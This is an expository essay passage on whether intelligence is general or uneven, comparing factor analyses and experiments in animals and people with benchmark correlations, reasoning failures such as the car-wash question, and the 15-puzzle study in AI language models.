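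Herrmann and colleagues compared three species, too few to show whether abilities rise together across species. Robert Deaner and colleagues (2006) combined published laboratory experiments on many groups of primates, covering several kinds of problem. They found that some groups did better than others fairly consistently, with great apes at the top, and found little sign of groups that excelled at only one kind of problem. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011) used reports of behaviour instead of tests. For each species, they counted published observations of innovation, learning from others, tool use, tactical deception and extracting food from hard-to-reach places, and corrected the counts for how much researchers had studied the species. Species with high counts for one behaviour tended to have high counts for the others, so a single factor could summarise much of the difference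 between species. In both lines of research, species with larger brains tended to score higher.

This is good evidence against a strong trade-off between domains, at least among primates, but weaker evidence for a general ability. Several great apes at the top of a ranking aren't independent pieces of evidence, because a single change in their common ancestor could have raised all their scores. Reader and colleagues' categories also overlap. A chimpanzee's first use of a stick to fish for termites can raise the counts for innovation, tool use and food extraction.

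Even if two abilities do correlate across species, they may not correlate among individuals of the same species. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* points out that two abilities could correlate across species without sharing a mechanism. Suppose fruit-eating primates need both a good memory for trees and good colour vision to find ripe fruit, while leaf-eaters have less need of either. The two abilities will correlate across species because the same diet favours both. But within one fruit-eating species, the individuals with the best memories might have no better colour vision than the rest.

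### General factors within species

Researchers have looked for a general factor by giving test batteries to many individuals of one species. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* reports one in cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, that accounted for a small part of the differences in performance on each task. The evidence for mice is more extensive. Repeated experiments in mice with five learning tasks found positive correlations across all the tasks and a first factor that accounted for 38 to 43 per cent of the variance, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, a 2024 paper that also reports a general factor in pigeons.

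Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed such findings in 2017 and argued that general intelligence isn't unique to people. They found the case strongest for rodents and primates, but stressed that a statistical factor must be validated before it can be called intelligence. They also argued that an animal with general learning ability can practise a skill until it looks like a specialised inborn module, a warning that applies to Ayumu. Their article appeared with many commentaries, some hostile. David Shuker and colleagues, for instance, denied that general intelligence helps to explain how cognition evolved.

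*General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, reports that a general factor explains 30 to 60 per cent of the variance in animals and about 40 per cent in people. These figures suggest that the minds of other animals are at least as general as ours, but the share depends heavily on the number of tests. If every pair of k tests correlates at r, the first principal component accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance, which falls towards r as tests are added.

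| Number of tests | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 53% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 37% |

Even three uncorrelated tests yield a component that accounts for a third of the variance, and in a small sample chance correlations will push this share higher. The mouse figures of 38 to 43 per cent, from five tasks, imply an average correlation of only about 0.23 to 0.29. Ten human tests with an average correlation of 0.3 give almost the same share, 37 per cent. So a smaller set of tests can produce a similar percentage with weaker correlations.

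Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, criticise animal research for relying on this kind of analysis, which can produce spurious results when misapplied. They instead examined the correlations between pairs of tasks. These were significantly positive in all four mammal species and in five of the seven bird species, but low on average. They regard the support for general intelligence in animals as fairly weak. By comparison, the average correlation was 0.35 among the healthy adults from Baltimore and Hartford, although differences in age raised it.

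Weak correlations may partly reflect poor measurement. An animal can't follow instructions, and it may be hungry one day and frightened the next. Cauchoix, Chaine and Morand-Ferron (2018) combined 44 studies of 25 species and found that individuals' performance was only modestly consistent across repeated tests. If each test had a reliability of 0.5, Spearman's correction would double the observed correlations. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* suggests that unreliable scores may explain why song sparrows, unlike most birds tested, did not show a single factor.

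Other faults have the opposite effect and can make a general factor appear where there is no general ability. One is a narrow battery of tests. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* reports one factor behind pheasants' scores on a set of problems, but every problem required the birds to learn which colour brought a reward. Even a battery that seems varied may test little besides this kind of learning, since a mouse in a maze, for example, also has to learn what leads to food. This explanation is like Thomson's for the human correlations, except that the tests share one large process rather than many small ones.

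Temperament is another possible cause. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024) found a common factor above narrower abilities in dogs, but describes that factor as only a statistical construct so far. The paper links it to how readily dogs explore and approach new things. Exploration may give a dog more chances to learn, and so improve its abilities over a lifetime. But a bold dog may also try harder on any unfamiliar task, in which case the common factor partly measures boldness. Age can also contribute to the factor when old dogs do worse on most tasks, as it does in people.

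Test batteries have usually left out social tasks, the kind on which Herrmann's children and chimpanzees differed. Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, included one in a battery for wild Australian magpies. Scores on the physical tasks correlated with one another but not with scores on the social task, which required a bird to remember where it had seen another find food. Because the battery had only one social task, the result could be peculiar to that task. Herrmann and colleagues' 2010 analysis of individual differences also points to divisions. Both the chimpanzees and the children had a separate factor for spatial tasks. The remaining physical tasks and the social tasks shared a single factor in the chimpanzees but had separate factors in the children.

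Individual animals seem to have profiles about as uneven as people's when each is measured against its own species. The typical scatter within an animal is 0.89 standard deviations when r is 0.2, compared with 0.84 within a person when r is 0.3. Some of the animal scatter is measurement error, so animals' true profiles could easily be more even than people's.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

The psychologist Euan Macphail was much more sceptical of species comparisons. In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), he proposed that researchers should assume there are no differences in intelligence among non-human vertebrates until an experiment shows one, and he argued that none had. He made an exception for humans because of language.

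Macphail's argument depends on what psychologists call contextual variables. Suppose species A learns a task faster than species B. A may be more intelligent, or it may see the display better, care more about the reward, find the lever easier to press or be less afraid of the room. To rule out these other explanations, an experimenter would have to vary factors such as the lighting, the reward and the apparatus, and show that B never catches up. Since nobody can try every combination, a defender of the null hypothesis can always suggest one that hasn't been tried.

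The corvid experiments are open to this objection. Kamil and colleagues rewarded nutcrackers and pinyon jays with pine seeds, but scrub jays and Mexican jays with mealworms. They had reason to think mealworms worked well for those two species, but two rewards are never exactly equal. The birds had also spent different lengths of time in the laboratory, though this probably didn't give the nutcrackers an advantage, since they were all new to experiments and several of the jays had taken part in earlier ones.

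Kamil answered Macphail by comparing the same species on very different tasks. A quirk of one apparatus might favour nutcrackers, but the same quirk is unlikely to recur when the birds dig in sand, avoid holes they have emptied and peck at lights. If each test had an independent quirk that was equally likely to favour either species, all three tests would favour nutcrackers one time in eight. Better results on all three still wouldn't rule out a general advantage, such as being calmer in captivity, that would help nutcrackers on every test.

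The better evidence for a specialised ability is therefore that nutcrackers excel at only some tasks. In 1995, Olson, Kamil and two colleagues tested the four species in the same kind of chamber on memory for colours and memory for positions. Nutcrackers did best with positions, but the ranking for colours did not follow how much each species depended on stored seeds. Calmness, hunger or skill at pecking should have helped with both tasks. Gibson and Kamil (2005), in *The fine-grained spatial abilities of three seed-caching corvids*, tested whether nutcrackers see small distances better. Birds had to judge the distance between two landmarks on a screen, and scrub jays and pinyon jays made finer distinctions than nutcrackers, so sharper perception can't explain why nutcrackers remember places better.

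Nutcrackers don't do best in every study. Gould-Beierle (2000), in *A comparison of four corvid species*, used a radial maze in which some food locations changed from trial to trial and others stayed the same. Pinyon jays and scrub jays did better than nutcrackers, which did no better than jackdaws, a species that doesn't store food. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* describes the early comparisons of hoarding and non-hoarding species as equivocal and hard to interpret, because species also differ in body shape and many other traits that can affect their scores.

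One remedy is to compare populations of a single species. In 2002, Vladimir Pravosudov and Nicola Clayton compared black-capped chickadees, small food-storing birds, from Alaska and Colorado. The birds from Alaska, where winters are harsher, cached more food and found it more efficiently. They also did better on a task that required memory for places, but not on a version that required memory for colours. Two populations of the same bird presumably see, peck and value seeds in much the same way, so their difference in spatial memory is harder to attribute to contextual variables than a difference between nutcrackers and jays.

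Brain studies provide independent support. *Adding the neuro to cognition* describes how damage to the hippocampus impaired chickadees' ability to retrieve stored food, and how hippocampus size varies across species with the amount of food they store. The fit is imperfect here too, since nutcrackers have a larger hippocampus for their brain size than pinyon jays, yet the two species did about equally well in both the caching room and the maze.

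These results make the strict null hypothesis hard to maintain for spatial memory, but Macphail's warning is still sound. In Ayumu's case, the contextual variable was practice, and his advantage with five numerals disappeared once people had practised enough. The warning also applies to correlations across species. A species that settles easily into captivity will do better on most laboratory tests, which could produce positive correlations like Deaner's without any difference in intelligence. However, Reader and colleagues found a similar pattern in reports of behaviour, and their ranking of species agreed with results from captivity. Their method has other faults, but it isn't affected by differences in how well animals adapt to laboratories.

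If Macphail were right, animal minds could still be uneven, because every species might share the same uneven profile, as Ana, Ben and Cara do.

### General ability with specialised peaks

The nutcrackers' memory is compatible with the correlations across primates, for the same reason that a positive manifold is compatible with people having uneven abilities. Suppose, for illustration, that abilities correlate at 0.6 across species and that, as in the earlier model, each score combines a common part with a part specific to the domain. A species one standard deviation above average in the common part scores 0.77 on a typical test. A second species is average in the common part but two standard deviations above average in the part specific to spatial memory. It scores 1.26 on spatial memory, well above the first species, but scores 0.77 lower than the first in a typical other domain.

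*A Modular Mind?* tried to estimate both components at once from the scores of individual apes and monkeys from seven species on tasks of memory, self-control and tracking or obtaining hidden objects. Species differences and domain-specific differences were about equally important, while differences between individuals of one species mattered little. The paper concludes that primate minds are at least partly modular, with particular skills responding to the demands each species faces.

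The specific parts of a person's profile look more or less random, at least from test scores alone, but across species, way of life can predict some of them. Balda and Kamil based their prediction about memory on what the birds eat in winter and how far they carry it, and most tests supported it for the widest contrast, between nutcrackers and scrub jays. The prediction is much less precise for species that live more alike. Nutcrackers depend on their caches somewhat more than pinyon jays do, but Kamil and colleagues admit that nobody has an objective way to say how large an ecological difference should be before it shows up in a test.

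## Experiments that change a problem's setting but not its structure

Macphail's contextual variables make it hard to compare species, but an experimenter studying one species or one AI model can change them on purpose. The experimenter poses the same problem in two settings that differ only in features irrelevant to the answer, such as whether a sum is about coconuts or bare numbers. If performance drops in the second setting, the skill depended on features of the first. This measures unevenness within a domain, which an average score for the domain does not show. Someone who gets 98 per cent of sums right at a market stall and 37 per cent on paper has the same average as someone who gets about 68 per cent in both.

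The inference holds only if nothing else relevant changes. A new setting can also make people nervous, demand more of their memory or change what the question means, and any of these could lower scores by itself.

### Arithmetic at the stall and at school

For *Mathematics in the streets and in schools* (1985), Nunes, Carraher and Schliemann tested five children aged 9 to 15 who sold food on the streets of Recife, Brazil. The researchers first posed as customers and asked what various purchases would cost. Later they gave the same children similar sums to do with pencil and paper. The children got 98 per cent right at the stall, 74 per cent when the sums were presented as word problems and 37 per cent when they were presented as bare numbers.

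One 12-year-old sold coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. When a customer wanted four, he started from the 105 he charged for three and added 35 to get 140. On paper, he tried to work out 4 × 35 using the school method. Four times 5 is 20, so he wrote 0 and carried 2. He then added the 2 to the 3 before multiplying by 4, instead of afterwards, and got 200.

The paper test therefore changed the boy's method as well as the setting, and five children is a very small sample. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, made the comparison with 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all of them calculated well at work and could also solve made-up market problems, but they failed at school-style sums that were no harder. Memorised prices, help from others, nervousness and weak incentives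 did not explain the difference. The study also tested 471 children from nearby schools who had never sold anything in a market. They did better on simple abstract sums, but only 1 per cent solved a market problem that more than a third of the working children solved.

This is a double dissociation between groups, so the results can't be explained just by paper sums being harder. Each group was good at the kind of arithmetic it had practised. If a test battery had only one arithmetic test, the kind of sum it used would determine which group ranked higher.

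### Far transfer

Researchers can also train people in one skill and test them on another. Psychologists call any benefit near transfer if the two skills are similar, as when practice at remembering digits improves memory for letters. They call it far transfer if the skills have little obvious in common, as when chess lessons improve performance in mathematics. Researchers usually express the benefit in standard deviations.

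In 2016, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies of teaching chess to schoolchildren and found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations. But few of these studies gave the comparison group an equally novel activity, so the excitement of something new may explain part of the benefit. In a trial with 100 English primary schools, pupils in the half that taught chess did no better in mathematics a year later than pupils in the other half. Sala and Gobet's 2020 analysis of music training found an average benefit of 0.18 standard deviations, which fell to about zero in studies that assigned children at random and gave the comparison group a different activity. Working memory training improved children's scores by 0.46 standard deviations on similar memory tasks but by only 0.12 on distant abilities, enough to move a child from the 50th to the 55th percentile.

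Two results are more encouraging about transfer. In 2019, Ronny Scherer and colleagues combined 105 studies of learning to program and found effect sizes of 0.75 for near transfer and 0.47 for far transfer. This seems to support AI developers' bet that a model that gets better at code will get better at everything, but the far-transfer abilities included mathematics and reasoning, which programming exercises fairly directly. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that each extra year of schooling raises IQ by one to five points. Because school covers many subjects, the gain may come from practice in many domains at once, with little transfer between them.

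Weak far transfer is compatible with Han van der Maas's mutualism, which explains the positive manifold by abilities that help one another grow, because the help can be too weak for a training study to detect. In the earlier example of ten abilities with m = 0.06, the abilities correlate at 0.3, yet training that raises one of them by 0.46 standard deviations eventually raises each of the others by only about 0.05.

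### Irrelevant details in word problems

In the best-known experiment of this kind on machines, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple school problems. In one of these problems, which Mitchell gives in her essay, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, whatever their size, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Every model they tested did worse on such problems than on the originals, and the worst affected lost about 65 per cent of its accuracy.

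A school problem rarely contains a number the pupil should ignore, so subtracting the five kiwis is partly a reasonable guess about what the questioner intends. Children make similar guesses. When French researchers told primary-school pupils around 1980 that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked for the captain's age, most of them calculated an answer. The Apple researchers didn't give their problems to people, so their results can't show how much more easily an irrelevant detail misleads a model than a child.

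Those models are now old. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models available in July 2026 by adding an irrelevant clause to everyday decisions, for example that a couch somebody wanted to move had a light grey cover. The clause changed the models' results by at most 2.3 percentage points. But the clause about the cover contains no number and suggests no calculation, so this was an easier test than the one with the kiwis.

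Irrelevant numbers still seem to mislead models. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests that can't succeed, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded them with figures that invite a calculation. The more irrelevant numbers a request contained, the less often the 12 models pointed out the problem and declined. Requests with more numbers may also differ in other ways, so the numbers may not explain the whole effect.

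### Walking to the car wash

The car-wash question from Karpathy's talk began as a post on the social network Mastodon in February 2026. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the person who posted it asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four said to walk. Wunderlich (2026) asked 53 models the question once each for *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a post for a company that sells access to such models. Eleven gave the right answer, "drive". When he asked each model ten more times, five were right every time, 33 were never right, and the other 15 varied.

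When the company Rapidata put the same question to 10,000 people, only 71.5 per cent said "drive". On that baseline, a model that said "walk" would be 1.6 standard deviations below the human average, rather than seven as in the earlier example. The participants may have answered in a hurry, since the test gave them two buttons and no reason to think hard. Li and colleagues' more careful human raters got 96.5 per cent right on questions of the same type, but that figure is too high because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which at least four of five raters agreed.

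A correct answer can be misleading when the reasoning behind it is poor. Perplexity's model Sonar correctly said "drive" on its first try, but argued that walking burns calories and that producing food pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In all ten repeats, it gave the same argument but concluded "walk".

A model may say "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it treats driving as the safe answer to all such questions. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues asked each question in two versions. In one, an unstated condition requires the more laborious action, as when somebody needs to move a couch and can't carry it. In the other, a small edit removes the condition, for example by replacing the couch with a lamp. A model's score is the percentage of the time it chose the laborious action when it was necessary, minus the percentage when it was unnecessary. A model that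 always says "drive" gets 100 minus 100, or zero.

| | Chosen when necessary | Chosen when unnecessary | Difference (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |

The best model matched the raters, and the other nine did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the questions where the condition applied, but fourth when the score also included the paired versions. Much of the apparent attention to hidden conditions was a general preference for the cautious option.

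The remaining failures were concentrated in one kind of condition. In a broader set of 500 prompts, 14 models averaged 61.5 per cent when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question. They averaged 82 to 93 per cent on other hidden conditions, such as a tool that can't do the job or a shop that doesn't offer the service. The fault therefore seems more specific than losing track of the user's goal, which is the explanation process overlap theory might suggest. Losing track of the goal should have made the models miss all these conditions about equally often.

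Li and colleagues also examined seven models with published parameters, which let them calculate exactly how probable each answer was. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

which is positive when the model prefers to walk. If the need for the car decided the matter, s would be negative at every distance. Instead it fell as the distance grew, in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. The need for the car only lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount. In six of the seven models, this amount was too small to outweigh the preference for walking short distances, and they switched to "drive" only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got the car wash right because it had little preference for walking in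 the first place. Its score was only 0.9 for a coffee shop 10 metres away, and the need for the car lowered that by about 2.5.

The models seem to have the relevant knowledge. When a model had gone along with an impossible request, Wu and colleagues asked it about the underlying fact without the misleading task, and it usually answered correctly. Some models mentioned the problem while carrying out the request. GLM-5.1 did so on 44 per cent of the items, while it identified the problem and declined on only 27 per cent. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, declined on 54.8 per cent. These rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that a strong model had got wrong.

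If a model has the knowledge, a better prompt might bring it out, but the improvement also depends on the setting. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that instructions to reason in a fixed series of steps produced correct answers to the car-wash question 100 per cent of the time in a ten-line prompt. The same instructions produced correct answers between 0 and 30 per cent of the time inside a 60-line prompt from a working product. Li and colleagues tried three general prompts on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved on the original, by 4 points.

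### A model trained on one puzzle

A commercial model's training data are mostly secret, so nobody can trace the car-wash error to its source. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small language model only on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order.

Bhatia wrote each game as a sentence. The first 16 symbols list the tiles and the empty square, each later symbol gives the tile that moves next, and a full stop marks a solved board. An ordinary program solved a million randomly scrambled boards, and the model learned to predict the next symbol in those sentences. Bhatia then tested it on 3,000 boards it had never seen. It made the same moves as the program on 2,996 of them, solved two more with different moves and failed on two. The model can't have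 memorised the answers, because there are over ten trillion possible boards and it had trained on a million.

Bhatia then gave the model a board only one move from the solution. It made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. When he gave it a board that was already solved, it did the same instead of stopping. The model assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97 per cent.

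This happened because easy boards are rare. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so there was about a 72 per cent chance that the million training boards included none. Every example therefore taught the model how to begin on a thoroughly scrambled board, and it presumably began the same way on boards that needed only a few moves.

The training data did contain nearly solved boards in another form, however. Every solution passes through a board one move from the end, so the data included the correct final move a million times. That move always followed a long list of earlier moves, and almost certainly never came straight after a description of the board. The position and the best move are the same in both cases, but what the model had learned about the position depended on whether it was given as a list of moves or as a description, much as the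 coconut seller's arithmetic depended on whether he was selling coconuts.

Bhatia points out that the model fails in the opposite direction from people, who master easy boards before hard ones. A person usually begins with an idea of what a finished puzzle looks like, whereas this model was only trained to continue sentences. Because the model is tiny and had one kind of training data, the result doesn't establish how often large models have such gaps, but it does show that the choice of training examples alone can produce a gap this strange. *BrainBench* (2026) gives a similar explanation for questions like the car wash one, on which the models it tested averaged 40 per cent. Models have learned from a great many examples that walking is nearly always sensible when a destination is near, and the car wash question describes one of the few exceptions.

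### The same logic problems for people and models

A fair comparison should give people and models the same items, and the selection task that Peter Wason introduced in 1966 is suitable for this. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 10 per cent of people get such abstract versions right. Even mathematicians fail more than half the time.

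In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox replaced the letters and numbers with drinks and ages. The rule was that beer drinkers must be over a certain age, and each card showed a person's drink or age. About 73 per cent of the participants correctly checked the beer drinker and the underage person, while none of them solved the abstract version. Leda Cosmides, who worked closely with Tooby, attributed such results to a specialised ability to detect people who cheat on social rules. This ability would be one of Tooby's "idiot savants".

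However, the two versions differ in more than their content. In the abstract task, participants judge whether a rule is true, while in the drinking task they assume that the rule is in force and look for who is breaking it. An underage beer drinker breaks the rule without making it false. So part of the improvement may come from an easier question.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and language models newly written items of three kinds. A later version of the paper covers five models, including GPT-3.5. The easiest items asked for a simple inference about sizes, and both people and models did well whatever the content. The second kind asked whether an argument was logically valid. For example, if all students read and some readers write essays, it doesn't follow that some students write essays, but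 people often accept the argument because its conclusion is true. They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form whose conclusion is that some students are professors. The models had the same bias, and the individual arguments that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models.

The third kind was the Wason task, in which participants had to choose exactly two cards, so guessing succeeds one time in six. People did no better than chance overall. Only the slowest 15 per cent, who took more than 80 seconds, did better than chance, and only on rules with realistic content. The models were more accurate than the people, and realistic content helped them too, though the improvement was only marginally significant in two of the five models.

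People and models also made somewhat different mistakes. People tended to choose the two cards that the rule mentions, such as D and 3. The models did this less often, but they more often chose a card to which the rule doesn't apply, equivalent to checking somebody with a soft drink in the drinking version. This difference is less certain than the shared effect of content, because it partly depended on how Lampinen and colleagues scored the models' answers.

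Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, especially when they can reason step by step. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) measured how much the believability of a conclusion affects a model's accuracy. When Qwen3-14B had to answer at once, it recognised 97 per cent of valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61 per cent of those with false ones, a gap of 36 points. It recognised invalid arguments more often when their conclusions were false, by 6 points. The two gaps averaged 21 points, which fell to 1.4 when the model wrote out its reasoning first. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) still found a bias towards believable conclusions in most of the 14 models it tested. A 2026 contest described in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) lowers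 a system's score if believability affects its answers.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a likely cause inside the models. A model represents "valid" and "true" by similar patterns of activity. The researchers could change a model's verdict from invalid to valid by adding the pattern for "true" while it was judging an argument. Nobody has shown that people's belief bias has the same cause.

Abe and colleagues tested nine models on 80 Wason problems about obligations and prohibitions and 80 about arbitrary facts. All nine did better on the first set. GPT-OSS-120B got 100 per cent of those right and 70 per cent of the others, while Qwen3-32B got 99 and 60 per cent. Both would easily beat most people on the abstract problems, but they share our weakness on them relative to their own average, so their ability profiles are higher than ours but have partly the same shape. However, Abe and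 colleagues took their human figures from earlier research rather than giving people the same 160 problems.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may share human reasoning errors because they copy them from the text they learn from. Or both may rely on content because it is usually a good guide, since most conclusions that people meet or write down are believable. If the first explanation is right, the shared errors are weak evidence about minds in general, because the models got their unevenness from humans. If the second is right, other systems that learn mainly from true statements should develop the same bias independently.

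### Nearby skills and strange errors

Mitchell says that one skill can often predict similar skills in people, but not in AI systems. She quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

The market children are a large exception among humans. They did far worse on paper than their work would suggest, and the schoolchildren likewise did far worse at the market than their written sums would suggest. These children had unusually narrow practice. Most participants in psychological studies attended broadly similar schools, so one reason their skills predict each other may be that they have practised the same range of things. A developer could in principle broaden a model's practice too, for instance by adding easy boards to the 15 puzzle data.

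For machines, Mitchell's claim fits the evidence better, but nobody has properly tested the contrast between machines and people. Researchers would have to give many pairs of similar problems to many people and many models, and compare how well success on one problem in a pair predicts success on the other. Li and colleagues have the pairs, but their human raters also decided which pairs stayed in the test, and this makes people look more consistent than they are.

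Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, can be made to give a photograph an absurd label by changes too slight for anyone to see. Critics such as Gary Marcus take these "adversarial" images as evidence that a classifier's apparent grasp of concepts is superficial. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people have blind spots too. Optical illusions fool nearly everybody, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

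They support the comparison with a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who trained a new classifier on altered images with the "wrong" labels. It then labelled ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the alterations must contain patterns that help to identify objects, although people can't see them. Such alterations can affect people too. When Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered images for less than a tenth of a second, the alterations made some wrong answers more likely.

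The comparison supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's limited conclusion that odd errors don't disprove general intelligence *on their own*. It does less to defend a system that makes such errors often, because people can usually work around an illusion. Someone who sees two equal lines as unequal can measure them and rely on the measurement, even though the lines still look unequal. Models sometimes have the information they need to correct an error but don't use it. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but then chose "walk".

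## Correlations across AI models

To learn whether models that do well in one domain also do well in others, researchers analyze models' scores the way psychologists analyze people's. Giving one model nearly identical questions shows only how uneven it is within a domain. Researchers instead make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, a fixed set of test items used to score AI systems. They usually convert each column to z-scores, with the models themselves as the reference group, and then run a factor analysis or principal component analysis on the correlations between columns.

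The answer so far is yes. Benchmarks nearly always correlate positively across models, and usually more strongly than mental tests do across people.

### The early studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 LLMs on 27 tasks. Scores on the tasks had an average correlation of 0.56. Three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text), explained 82 per cent of the variance. The factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, so the data don't rule out a general factor above them. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the three-factor account fitted rather poorly with so few LLMs.

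The same data show a possible trade-off. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what users ask, was associated with better reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse language modelling (−0.50). The factor scores for different sizes of GPT-3 suggest that the trade-off depends on model size. The tuned versions of the three smaller models scored 1.1 to 3.5 units (roughly standard deviations) lower on language modelling than the originals, and no better on reasoning. The tuned versions of the largest model scored higher on both. OpenAI may have changed other things between versions, so tuning may not account for all of these differences, but they would fit the idea that abilities compete for a model's capacity mainly when that capacity is limited.

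A larger study found a single strong factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates until 591 were left. Across 12 tests the average correlation was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people. (Some later papers give 85 per cent, which isn't the figure in the published article.)

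Part of this difference comes from measurement. A model can answer thousands of questions without tiring, and the median reliability of its tests was 0.97. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of human subtests at 0.75 to 0.80 in practice and the average correlation between them at 0.45 to 0.50. Spearman's correction for unreliability raises the human correlation to about 0.6 and the models' correlation to only 0.75, which narrows the gap to about 0.15.

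*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. A family is a set of models that one developer trains in much the same way at different sizes. The first principal component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance in scores, and the first three together explained about 97 per cent. Within each family, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training raised a model's score on the first component by about the same amount. Computing power is therefore an obvious candidate for the cause of the common factor in AI models, whereas human g has no such obvious candidate.

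### Newer models

The models in those studies are now old, but the pattern has persisted. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, used leaderboard data from 6 July 2026. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses data from the same leaderboard for different benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for models released up to the end of 2025. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers agentic benchmarks, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps.

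| | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | 8 | 54 | 74% |

Krakauer's 90 per cent isn't much stronger evidence than the rest, because he used only five benchmarks. By the formula used earlier for animals, his figure implies an average correlation of 0.88, while Zhu's 79 per cent implies 0.78.

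On agentic benchmarks, a model needs a "harness", the software that gives it tools and passes on its actions. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* also reports results for 16 combinations of models and harnesses. In those results, the first component's share fell to 67 per cent, and a second component, which the paper attributes to the harness, accounted for 10 per cent. Part of a model's apparent ability profile therefore comes from its harness.

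Zhu's work shows that one dominant factor can still miss some of the variation in scores. Zhu found just one factor by the usual statistical rule, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data would produce. But when Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, three factors predicted them better than one. The gain was small, about 4 per cent of the variance for the four benchmarks of paid professional or agentic work, and it disappeared with some prediction methods.

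In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered public scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, though only 23 per cent of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. Among models scored on the same benchmarks, two factors explained over 90 per cent of the variance. Five benchmarks were enough to predict the rest of a model's public scores with a median error of about four points out of 100. Running the other 128 can still be useful for showing where a model fails.

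Some researchers think the general factor is weakening. In Krakauer's data, its share of the variance fell from 92 per cent for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent for those released after September 2024, when developers began to sell models trained to reason at length before answering. However, the second figure comes from only four models, and Zhu found no such drop in a much larger sample of newer models.

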